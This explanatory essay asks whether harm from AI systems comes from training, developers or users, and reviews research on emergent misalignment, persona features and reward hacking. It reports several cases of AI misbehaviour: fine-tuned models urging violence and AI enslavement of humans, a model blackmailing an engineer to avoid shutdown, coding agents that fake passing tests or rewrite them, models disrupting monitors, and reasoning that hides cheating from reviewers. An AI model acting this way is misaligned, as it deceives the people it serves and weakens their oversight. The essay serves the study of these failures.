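# Training, developers or users: where harm from AI systems comes from, and whether "guns don't kill people" applies

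## What does it mean to blame the training or the developers?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system such as a chatbot is software whose behaviour comes mostly from training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers until the output fits a body of examples or earns a good score. Programmers do not write the behaviour line by line, so when such a system does harm, people disagree about where the harm came from. Some blame the training, meaning the data and scores that shaped the system. Some blame the company that built it, for what it wanted or neglected, and others blame whoever typed the request. One side compares AI to a gun and borrows the slogan "guns don't kill people". Another comparison is with the human psychopath, who is dangerous by nature.

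Comparisons like these have some effect on what people want done. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, which reviews 55 analogies for AI, including "tool" and "weapon", cites a 2011 experiment on how people respond to metaphors for crime. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order measures more than those who read about it as a "virus", though most people in both groups favoured them. It is hard to judge any such comparison for AI without knowing how a model comes to behave as it does.

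### From raw text to a customer's question

Suppose an appliance shop runs a chatbot on its website, using a model it rents from an AI company. A customer asks about a heater that smells of burning. The chatbot replies that new heaters often do and that she can keep using it. The heater, which the manufacturer had recalled a month earlier, sets fire to her kitchen.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose model into stages, starting with data collection. Staff and contract workers gather text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. They decide which sources to use and what to filter, but they can read only a small fraction of the text. It may therefore include material that nobody specifically chose, such as a forum thread in which one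 stranger assures another that a burning smell is normal.

Pretraining comes next. The model is a network of connected units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts what follows. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve similar predictions. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The company decides how large the network is, what text goes in and when to stop, but not which patterns the weights end up encoding, because the algorithm finds those. The result is a "base model", which continues a text with something that could plausibly follow it. Given the customer's question about her heater, it might write an answer or three more questions from imaginary customers.

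The company turns this base model into an assistant by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, a step known as fine-tuning. Here the examples might be several thousand conversations in which a polite assistant helps a shopper. The people who write or select the examples set the tone, but they don't control how broadly the model generalizes from them. A model trained on many courteous and reassuring answers about late deliveries may also give reassuring answers about smoke, even though no example dealt with smoke.

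In reinforcement learning, the company lets the model produce answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A program can check answers in arithmetic or computer code. For conversation, the score usually comes from human raters who say which of two answers they prefer. The company picks the raters, writes their instructions and decides how to score answers. Suppose that in the heater case the raters tended to prefer a warm, confident answer to one that admitted ignorance and told the customer to unplug the heater. Nobody asked for false reassurance, but a score that rewards confidence will also reward it when the model has no facts to be confident about. The company then tests the model and keeps training and testing it until a person decides that the results are good enough.

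The shop then writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the customer types anything. The prompt tells the chatbot to be friendly and, if it can, to solve the problem without passing the customer to a member of staff. The shop also connects the model to the order database and the refund form, so that the chatbot can act as well as talk. (A system with enough tools, and software that lets it work through many steps towards a goal, is called an agent.) The shop does not connect the list of recalled products. These are ordinary business decisions, and someone could say who made each one. But nobody at the shop wrote the sentence about the heater, or could have read it before it appeared on the customer's screen.

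The last stage is use. The customer decides what to ask and how, and she happens to ask whether the smell is normal, which invites a yes. The model computes its reply from her words, the system prompt and its weights, and no person reviews the reply before she reads it. Afterwards, the company and the shop can study complaints and change the system, if they have decided to pay someone to do that.

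### Developers, deployers and users

The story involves three groups of people. The *developer* is the organisation that trains the model. The *deployer* puts the model into a product or service and sets the conditions of its use. The *user* gives the system its tasks. One company often fills two of these roles, as OpenAI does when it trains GPT-5 and also runs ChatGPT. Different companies can also fill them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft, which deployed its Bing chatbot on top of OpenAI's GPT-4. The victim may be the user, like the woman with the heater, or a neighbour who never used the chatbot.

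Some people also blame the system itself. Nguyen and colleagues had 199 Americans act as mock jurors in invented cases of unintended harm, and about a third of them assigned some of the fault to the AI. The law has to assign that fault to someone else, since an AI system is not a legal person and cannot compensate anyone.

How much blame a developer, deployer or user deserves depends a good deal on what they had in mind. Someone *intends* a harm when it is their aim or the means they chose to achieve their aim, as it would be if the shop had told the chatbot to talk customers out of refunds they were owed. A developer *foresees* a harm without intending it if its own tests show the model reassuring people who describe dangerous faults, and it releases the model anyway. It *neglects* the harm if it never ran such a test although a careful company would have. It is *unable to foresee* the harm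 if no test we could reasonably have expected of it would have revealed the problem.

For AI, the difficult distinction is between neglect and honest ignorance. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in the world, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A developer can therefore test in good faith and miss something. But a developer that knows its tests have these limits also knows, in a general way, that some harmful behaviour will get through. Reasonable people differ on whether that general knowledge counts as foreseeing a particular harm, and much of the disagreement over developers' blame is about this question.

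Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants to judge a case in which a user told an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts. The developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors to market. Participants blamed the user most, but they judged that the developer was in the best position to foresee the harm, with an average score of 81 out of 100. In a second version, the developer had never run the security tests, and participants judged it about as causal and as blameworthy as the developer that ignored its results. This suggests that the public doesn't distinguish sharply between ignoring a known risk and failing to test for it. However, the user's request also differed between the two versions, because the user in the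 second asked only for money and never mentioned hacking.

### Three questions inside "because of"

Someone who says that the fire happened "because of the training" may be making any of three claims. The first is about what caused the behaviour, which is a factual question about data, scores, prompts and tools. The second is about who is morally responsible, and on the usual view of present AI systems, only people and organisations can be. The third is about where prevention would work best, which may not be where the harm started and may be under the control of someone who did nothing wrong.

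A fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018 illustrates the difference between blaming the training, the developers and the users. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision software. But *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) reports that later investigations found the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that system off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

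A disabled brake caused the car's behaviour, so better training data for the vision software would have changed nothing. The people who disabled it are morally responsible, and arguably so are the managers who allowed a safety function to be weighed against a demonstration. Zwetsloot and Dafoe grant that more and better engineers might have helped prevent the death, but argue that lowering the risk also means changing the incentives, through regulation and liability rules that every company knows about in advance. A legislature could therefore have been well placed to prevent the death without being to blame for it in the way the engineers were.

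### The but-for test

The standard way to identify causes is what lawyers call the but-for test, under which a factor caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Uber's vision software was not a cause by this test, because the harm would have happened anyway.

The test rules out some factors but doesn't rank the rest. Without the raters' taste for confident answers, there might have been no false reassurance. There would also have been no fire if the shop had connected the recall list or the manufacturer had built a sound heater, so all three factors pass. Passing doesn't establish fault, which is why Nguyen and colleagues taught their mock jurors to also ask whether the party had failed to take care and whether it could have foreseen the harm.

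Ordinary judgement also separates causing harm from being to blame for it. In another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, again with a user who orders an AI system to hack bank accounts, participants estimated how likely the loss would have been without the user and without the AI. The averages were almost the same, 24 and 22 out of 100, so the two were about equal by the but-for test. Participants rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. These results show that people can consider the system about as necessary to the harm as its user and still blame the user far more, but opinions about an invented case cannot establish who deserves blame.

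The test is hard to apply to AI for two reasons. First, the answer depends on what would have replaced the missing factor. If the shop would otherwise have rented a rival's model with the same habit of reassuring users, the fire would have happened anyway, and the developer whose model gave the fatal advice would not count as a cause. We can fix this by asking what would have happened if the developer had trained its model more carefully, which is usually what people mean. Second, finding out what a model would have done without a certain batch of text requires training it again without that batch, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers mostly run the comparison on smaller models or on the cheaper later stages of training, and then have to argue that the result carries over.

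### Misuse, accident and structural risk

Writers on AI risk usually sort harms into three categories. *Misuse* is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system. An *accident*, or *malfunction*, is harm caused by a system behaving in a way nobody intended. *Structural risk* is harm that arises from competition, incentives or institutions, and would have been much the same even if any one person or system had behaved better.

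The labels mix cause with intent, and different authors define them differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) divides accidents into misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and mistakes, where the system does not know that its output will cause harm. It uses "knowingly" so broadly that the word covers a bias picked up in training, so the heater advice could count as either. It also defines both misuse and misalignment as going against the developer's intent, which leaves no obvious place for harm that the developer wanted or did not bother to avoid. David Krueger's *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* makes the related complaint that negligence is neither accident nor misuse. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposes dropping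 the distinction between misuse and misalignment, arguing that misusing an agent will mostly consist of telling it to do something on its own.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, a database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, sorts risks more finely. It classifies each one by whether a human or an AI system took the decisive action, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. The kitchen fire would presumably be classified as an unintentional result of an AI system's action after deployment. That is accurate, but it leaves out the raters, the system prompt and the missing recall list.

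Zwetsloot and Dafoe make the same criticism of the terms "misuse" and "accident", which they think direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. If one looks beyond the car and asks why the brake was off, the Uber crash becomes a case of structural risk rather than an accident.

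## Can training data alone make a system dangerous?

In 2018, researchers at the MIT Media Lab built an image-captioning program called Norman to show how much a system's output depends on its training examples. They explain on the project page that they trained it on captions from a Reddit forum devoted to images of death. They then ran it on Rorschach inkblots, alongside a standard captioning network trained on MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs. In one result printed in Discover magazine, the standard network captioned a blot "a close up of a wedding cake on a table", while Norman captioned it "man killed by speeding driver".

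An inkblot has no correct caption, so the network's caption comes almost entirely from its training. The researchers wanted to illustrate their claim that people often blame algorithms for bias when the fault lies in the data. Discover gave a more practical example, a lending system that learns from decades of banks refusing mortgages to black neighbourhoods and continues to refuse them.

But Norman's captions were grim because its examples were grim, and a network that had learned the task perfectly would have done the same. Norman could only describe pictures, so nobody could have tested it for a wider effect. Its makers called it a "psychopath", but it had no goals, and they had picked the forum on purpose to get this result. A more serious worry about training data would need evidence that bad examples of one thing can make a system behave badly at something else.

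### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported evidence of this kind in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026; finding first released in February 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asks for help with a program and the answer is code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. In one, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code copies the file but also gives everyone on the computer permission to read, change or run the copy. The researchers removed any mention of security from the requests, so the user has no reason to expect a flaw.

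After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks, as expected. The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world and how to make money quickly. A second copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, and the researchers discarded answers that made no sense.

The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. The fine-tuned model suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband, suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines that might make them woozy, and wrote that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*, broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. The rate rose to about 50% when they repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-4.1,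 while weaker models showed almost no effect. If that pattern holds, a test on a small, cheap model could miss a problem that appears in a large one.

The 20% is an average over eight questions the researchers selected, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of ordinary conversations with such a model would go wrong. Betley and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. Any rate above zero is still surprising, given what the examples contained.

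### What the comparison models rule out

Any fine-tuning disturbs a model somewhat, so the researchers trained several other models for comparison. They trained one on similar coding tasks with sound code as the answers, and it did not become misaligned in this way. This rules out both fine-tuning in general and prolonged training only on code as the cause.

Weakened safety training does not seem to explain the insecure-code models' behavior. The researchers compared them with models they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Those models complied, but they volunteered harmful answers to innocent questions far less often than the insecure-code models did. The insecure-code models also mostly kept refusing when a user openly asked for something harmful. So broad misalignment and the loss of refusals can each occur largely without the other.

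The most important comparison used the same insecure code but changed the request so that the user explicitly asked for code with a vulnerability, for example for a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not show the effect. The flawed code was the same in both sets, so it cannot have been enough by itself to cause the effect.

Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the answers makes the difference. In the original dataset, an assistant slips security flaws into the code of someone who trusts it, while in the other it gives a teacher the insecure code she asked for. The comparison doesn't exclude a less dramatic explanation. A model might well have written insecure code on request even without this training, so training on the classroom version may just change it less. On either explanation, nobody could tell the harmful dataset from the harmless one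 by inspecting the code, because both contain the same security flaws.

In a further experiment, the researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then deleted the instructions and kept almost 15,000 of the sequences. Numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911, appeared often. GPT-4o fine-tuned on these sequences also gave harmful answers, most often when the questions were formatted like the training data. Sequences from a model without the evil instructions had almost no such effect.

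In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a base model. It also became misaligned, so the effect does not depend on how companies turn base models into assistants. The measurement was less precise because this model answered every question with code, and the researchers had to decide whether the code was harmful in a new way or merely insecure.

### Does the model take on a character?

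The leading explanation starts with pretraining. A model that learns to predict the words of nurses, internet trolls and villains in novels has to learn, in some form, what kind of person is speaking. If fine-tuning then trains it to give trusting users flawed code, it could learn to change only its code, or it could make everything it writes a little more like the work of someone who would do such a thing, and so pick up that person's other habits.

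In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that broke down the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning the model on bad advice or insecure code, and kept the 1,000 whose activity increased most. Then they *steered* the model with each one, adding some amount of the feature to the model's internal activity while it wrote.

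Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest responded mostly to speech by morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers without any fine-tuning, and subtracting it from the misaligned models removed most of their harmful answers. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the feature and the behaviour followed. They also trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, by rewarding bad answers. A "bad boy persona" appeared in the reasoning of some of these models.

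Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the exercise on four smaller models whose weights are public. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice led to harmful answers 17% to 35% of the time. For models trained on sound advice in the same fields, the rate never exceeded 0.5%. In one model, steering with a single feature raised the rate to 62%. However, only about a fifth of the features the researchers had picked as likely candidates could induce misalignment, and different features induced different kinds, such as megalomania or lectures on how men and women should behave.

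Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think talk of personas is a mistake. They took 822 prompts that people had sent to chatbots and measured how close each was to the fine-tuning examples in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance grew. If fine-tuning had given the model an evil character, we would expect harmful answers to near and distant prompts alike. Li and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they used a prompt to make a model play an evil character, with no trend in harm by distance.

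Researchers rewrote datasets to present the same content as either advice or computer code. On average, the code version produced about half as much misalignment. They also identified an internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that fine-tuning changes a model's whole character. I don't think they refute the more modest claim that it strengthens certain character-like features, and more so in situations that resemble the training examples. The steering experiments support that claim, and Betley and colleagues had already found in their number-sequence experiments that format matters.

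Another challenge is that models can become misaligned after training on data that implies no bad intent. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned models on strange but harmless preferences. After training on odd aesthetic tastes, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned. After training on scatological preferences, 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) were. Another team had reported 4% from deliberately insecure code. Nobody in the preference examples means anyone harm, so implied bad intent cannot be the whole explanation. A defender of the persona account could reply that someone who says they love out-of-tune recorder solos is also a recognisable type, perhaps one who enjoys provoking people. That may be right, but an account that can explain the results from any dataset in this way doesn't predict much.

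Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the usual single misalignment rate depends on the judge model, the cut-off and the questions asked. Two models with the same rate can misbehave in quite different ways.

The evidence that misalignment can be repaired quickly is also weaker than it first looked. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly quick recovery in a smaller model they had trained on risky financial advice, after only 40 examples of safe advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model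 again. Their model and data differed from those Wang and colleagues used, so the earlier result may stand, but developers should not count on a quick fix.

### Does writing about hostile AI make AI hostile?

If models pick up characters from their training text, they may pick up bad ones, because the internet is full of stories and essays in which AI systems deceive people and refuse to be switched off. In March 2025, Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that a model may pick up bad goals partly because its pretraining text includes posts warning that advanced AI will have them. He asked for experiments, first at small scale and then at an AI company. A comment beneath the essay noted that researchers had fine-tuned models on documents of this kind, but it was unclear whether the effect would stay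 strong if the same text were spread thinly through pretraining. Turner told Transformer, for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models of 6.9 billion weights each, small by current standards, which differed only in what their pretraining text contained about AI. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers replaced about 9% of the documents to remove most discussion of AI. The third got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and misbehave. The fourth got the ordinary text plus a similar quantity of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well. The synthetic documents were written as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters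 and science fiction.

To test the models, the researchers told each one that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for another 1,503, to see whether any effect would carry over to them. The figures below show how often each model chose the misaligned action.

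| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories of bad AI had less effect than Turner's worry might suggest. The rate rose by six points on the questions the documents covered and not at all on the others. A model picking at random between the two options would score 50%, so the third model's 51% looks more like indifference than hostility. Examples of good AI had a far larger effect, which extended to situations the documents had not described.

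The researchers then trained all four models into assistants in the same way. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest answers, the model pretrained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model pretrained on text about misbehaving AI now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. Adding the bad documents late in pretraining did produce lasting increases in misalignment. The models were too small for realistic tasks with tools, and pretraining was too expensive to repeat each run and measure how much the results vary by chance.

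Anthropic has reported something similar about a much larger system. In up to 96% of runs of a fictional test scenario, its model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes two hypotheses. The behaviour might have come from pretraining, with later training failing to remove it, or the later training might have accidentally rewarded it. Anthropic now thinks the first is largely right, partly because when it ran a reduced version of the later training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and then levelled off.

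As The Next Web (2026) reported, Anthropic's researchers attributed the blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Part of their evidence is that training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, together with stories about admirable AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But this training could help even if hostile stories hadn't caused the behavior. To show that they did, someone would have to pretrain a comparable model without them. Tice and colleagues did roughly that at small scale, but their filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, so their result cannot separate the effect of hostile stories from that of dry technical articles. Anthropic also doesn't attribute the blackmail to internet text alone, since it says that its own safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chat and contained no examples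 of a model using tools.

### What is known about ordinary data

One objection to most of these experiments is that nobody would train a product on 6,000 pieces of sabotaged code. According to Vetter and colleagues, language models generated every dataset known to cause emergent misalignment. People also make mistakes and write unpleasant things, but their writing has had a weaker effect. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written text, they found broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

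Vetter and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They searched a million web pages for the ones that most strongly activated the persona features. These included a good deal of fiction about villains, accounts of coercion and control, and opinionated blog posts. They turned the pages into question-and-answer pairs, keeping the human author's content and tone, and fine-tuned three models on them. No run produced more than 4.6% harmful answers, and in the run that reached this figure about a third of the output was incoherent.

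A model then wrote fresh questions and answers, using the same pages only as inspiration. The rate of harmful answers rose to 10.4%, and less than a tenth of the output was incoherent. The comparable rate was 4% when the inspiration came from random web pages. So the subject matter contributes, and so does something about its presentation, perhaps the question-and-answer form or the phrasing that language models use. Nobody seems to have taken the obvious next step of paying people to write harmful answers in the same form.

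Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixes of good and bad examples. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when three quarters of the code was insecure. A developer is unlikely to include that much bad data by accident. However, the toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still passed every test for misalignment. The researchers also cite earlier work in which attackers changed a model's behaviour by planting a much smaller share of bad examples.

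No one has shown that fine-tuning on ordinary human text, with its usual errors and nastiness, makes a sound model broadly harmful. Ordinary text does seem to matter in pretraining, since Tice and colleagues lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31% just by filtering the existing data. But the objection depends on a firmer line between ordinary and artificial data than there is. Anthropic, for example, made some of its safety training data by sampling answers from its own model and selecting the ones it wanted. A flaw in a process like this could spread through thousands of examples before anyone read them.

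## Can a training objective produce harm that its designers did not want?

Reinforcement learning can go wrong even without bad training examples, such as insecure code or stories about hostile AI. If the score is slightly wrong, training can strengthen behaviour that nobody demonstrated or wanted.

Researchers call the score used in training the *proxy reward*, written here as R′, and what the designers actually want the *intended reward*, R. Training requires a score for every attempt, but designers can seldom score what they want directly. A company that wants reliable software can't wait five years to see whether each function holds up, so it counts passed tests. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) compare this to lossy compression, because many considerations are reduced to one score and very different attempts can receive the same one. For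 example, a program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem gives full marks to both a valid proof and a made-up argument that ends in the right number.

The gap does little damage while R′ and R rise together, as they usually do at first. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that designers choose a proxy because it tracks R under the system's initial behaviour. But training changes that behaviour, and the proxy can stop tracking R. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system earns a high R′ in a way that leaves R low.

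### Paying a coding agent for passed tests

Suppose a company trains a coding agent on a task with ten tests. R′ is the number of tests the computer records as passed. R is the number of cases, out of ten real ones from customers, that the finished program handles correctly. The agent has three strategies:

- It can work carelessly, which earns R′ = 3 and R = 3.
- It can work carefully, which earns R′ = 8 and R = 8, because two of the cases are very hard.
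- It can write a line that ends the program and reports success before any test has run. The computer records ten passes, so R′ = 10, but the program does nothing and R = 0.

Before training, the agent works carelessly in 900 attempts out of 1,000, carefully in 99, and exits early in one. Each round of training multiplies the frequency of each strategy by its R′ and then rescales the frequencies so that they add up to 100%. Real algorithms use more complicated rules, but they also favour strategies that score above average.

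| Rounds of training | Careless | Careful | Early exit | Average R′ | Average R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 6% | 91% | 3% | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 0% | 53% | 47% | 8.9 | 4.3 |
| 40 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 10.0 | 0.1 |

Training does what the company hoped at first, and R peaks at about 7.6 after six or seven rounds. By then careless work has nearly disappeared, and each further round multiplies the ratio of early exits to careful work by 10/8. After 40 rounds the agent is worse than it was before training, but R′ has improved throughout, so a company that watched only R′ would have no reason to stop.

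One common precaution is to penalise the model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* proves that a suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in R, as long as the proxy tracked R to begin with.

The company could also repair the tests so that an early exit counts as a failure. That would help, but the agent might then find another trick, such as returning the expected answers without computing anything. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of R. They prove that almost no proxy is unhackable if the agent may use any strategy or any random mixture of strategies. The only exceptions are when the proxy ranks every strategy exactly as R does, or when either the proxy or R gives every strategy the same score.

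The theorem shows that a harmful shift in behaviour exists, but not that training will find it. In the example, an agent that never tried the early exit would have settled on careful work. A more capable agent is likely to try more things, which is one reason to expect the problem to persist as models improve. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that reward hacking is a structural consequence of optimising proxies with capable models rather than an artefact of particular training choices. Developers still play a part in it. They can't choose a perfect proxy, but they choose which proxy to use, how long to optimise for it, and whether anyone reads the programs that scored 10.

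### The right score and the wrong goal

A system can also learn the wrong thing from a correct score. Thing of Things' blog essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* gives the example of a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim. Or perhaps the child was wearing a hat, and the drone had learned to shoot people with hats because all the soldiers in its training data wore them and all the civilians were bareheaded. In that case, "shoot soldiers" and "shoot people with hats" would have earned the same score on every training example, so the score would not have favored either rule during training.

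Shah, Varma and colleagues define this failure more precisely in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). In the new situation, the system must still have the abilities that the intended task requires, but its behaviour must fit some other goal better than the intended one. They don't claim that the system desires that other goal.

Researchers demonstrated this with an agent that moves through a simulated landscape and earns a reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then substituted a bot that always used a wrong order. The agent kept following the new bot as its rewards turned negative, even though it could observe those rewards. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and earned roughly zero reward, so it did more damage when it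 could still navigate well.

If an early exit earns full marks, the developer has to fix the score. The drone that learned to go by hats has a sound score, so its developer instead has to add bareheaded soldiers and civilians in hats to the training. Shah, Varma and colleagues trained another agent to collect apples, and shields against monsters, in episodes of 25 steps. Monsters were nearly always present in those episodes, and in longer ones the agent kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone. Training on episodes of 100 steps solved the problem. Developers can therefore do something about wrongly learned goals if they guess which situations are missing from the training, but the missing situations are easier to identify after the system has caused harm.

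Both failures can occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, and they can be difficult to tell apart in a finished product. The Thing of Things essay mentions coding assistants that rewrite a test so that it passes. It attributes this to their having learned in training to make tests pass, which isn't always the same as writing the code a user wants. If such tricks earned full marks during training, the score was wrong; otherwise, the assistant drew the wrong lesson from a sound score. An outsider can't tell which of these happened from the rewritten test alone.

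A commenter on the essay objected that this usage would count almost any deviation from ideal behaviour as misalignment, including an ordinary software bug. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* excludes systems that simply break, which answers part of the objection. The commenter also argued that people originally worried about misalignment because they feared machines that act as if hostile, and the definition doesn't address this. An assistant that cheats on tests is very different from such a machine, unless the cheating leads to something else.

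### Cheating that spreads beyond the tests

A training objective can produce harm that its designers did not want, according to *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. The researchers first gave a model knowledge of some ways to cheat on coding tests, either by describing the cheats in its instructions or by training it on synthetic documents about them. They then applied reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training, where the cheats worked. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe this method in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and repeated it at the UK AI Security Institute.

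The models that learned to cheat later misbehaved in unrelated evaluations, including ones named "Monitor Disruption" and "Frame Colleague". Training had rewarded them only for passing coding tests. This resembles the emergent misalignment that training on insecure code caused in GPT-4o, except that here the model produced the bad answers itself and training reinforced them.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that learning to cheat no longer had the same wider effect if the training instructions said that cheating on the tests was acceptable. One explanation is that a model that cheats against its developers' wishes learns to be the kind of assistant that does bad things, while a model that cheats with permission learns only to follow an odd instruction. Researchers call giving this permission *inoculation prompting*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports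 that Anthropic has used it in training its commercial models. It is a strange remedy because it leaves the faulty score uncorrected.

Golechha and colleagues tested whether the result held outside one company, using two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models, all with public weights. They took difficult programming problems and made the scoring vulnerable to three cheats, one of which was the early exit. In one version, they described the cheats in the instructions and asked the models not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat under most of the training settings. In another version, they trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the cheats and gave no hints afterwards. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

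The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. Among the Olmo models trained on the documents, the overall misalignment rate ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the misalignment came from Frame Colleague, where the rate reached 65% in one run. On the open questions that Betley and colleagues used, the rate never exceeded 3.5%. The researchers also trained comparison models in the same way but with the cheats disabled. The larger Olmo model was significantly more misaligned than its comparison model. The difference was less clear for the smaller one, because its comparison model had also become more misaligned. When the researchers combined the documents with the hints, the largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned.

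The researchers also looked at the penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour. With a higher penalty, models still learned to cheat, but they more often wrote reasoning that seemed to solve the problem honestly. A developer who read that reasoning to catch cheats would have missed many of them. The researchers don't claim that the penalty caused this, since they ran only a few comparisons.

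They also got no clear result from giving the model permission to cheat. They trained a small Olmo model under six wordings, which ranged from forbidding the cheats to requesting them. The model learned to cheat under all six, and the highest rates on Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague came from wordings meant to inoculate it. This is weak evidence against Anthropic's finding, because they tested only one model and used a setting that they later found tends to produce less misalignment. But it suggests that a developer shouldn't assume the remedy will work on a different model.

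The more serious doubt is that the remedy can seem to work while hiding misalignment instead of preventing it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) added a sentence to the training prompt about how the test would pass, and two models exploited a loophole in nearly 100% of attempts. Without the sentence, they almost never did. The cheating had become tied to the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar tie when they fine-tuned models on harmful examples, such as insecure code or obvious lies, with an inoculating instruction attached. The models behaved well on the usual questions but misbehaved when a system prompt resembled the instruction used in training, even if the new prompt was innocent or meant the opposite.

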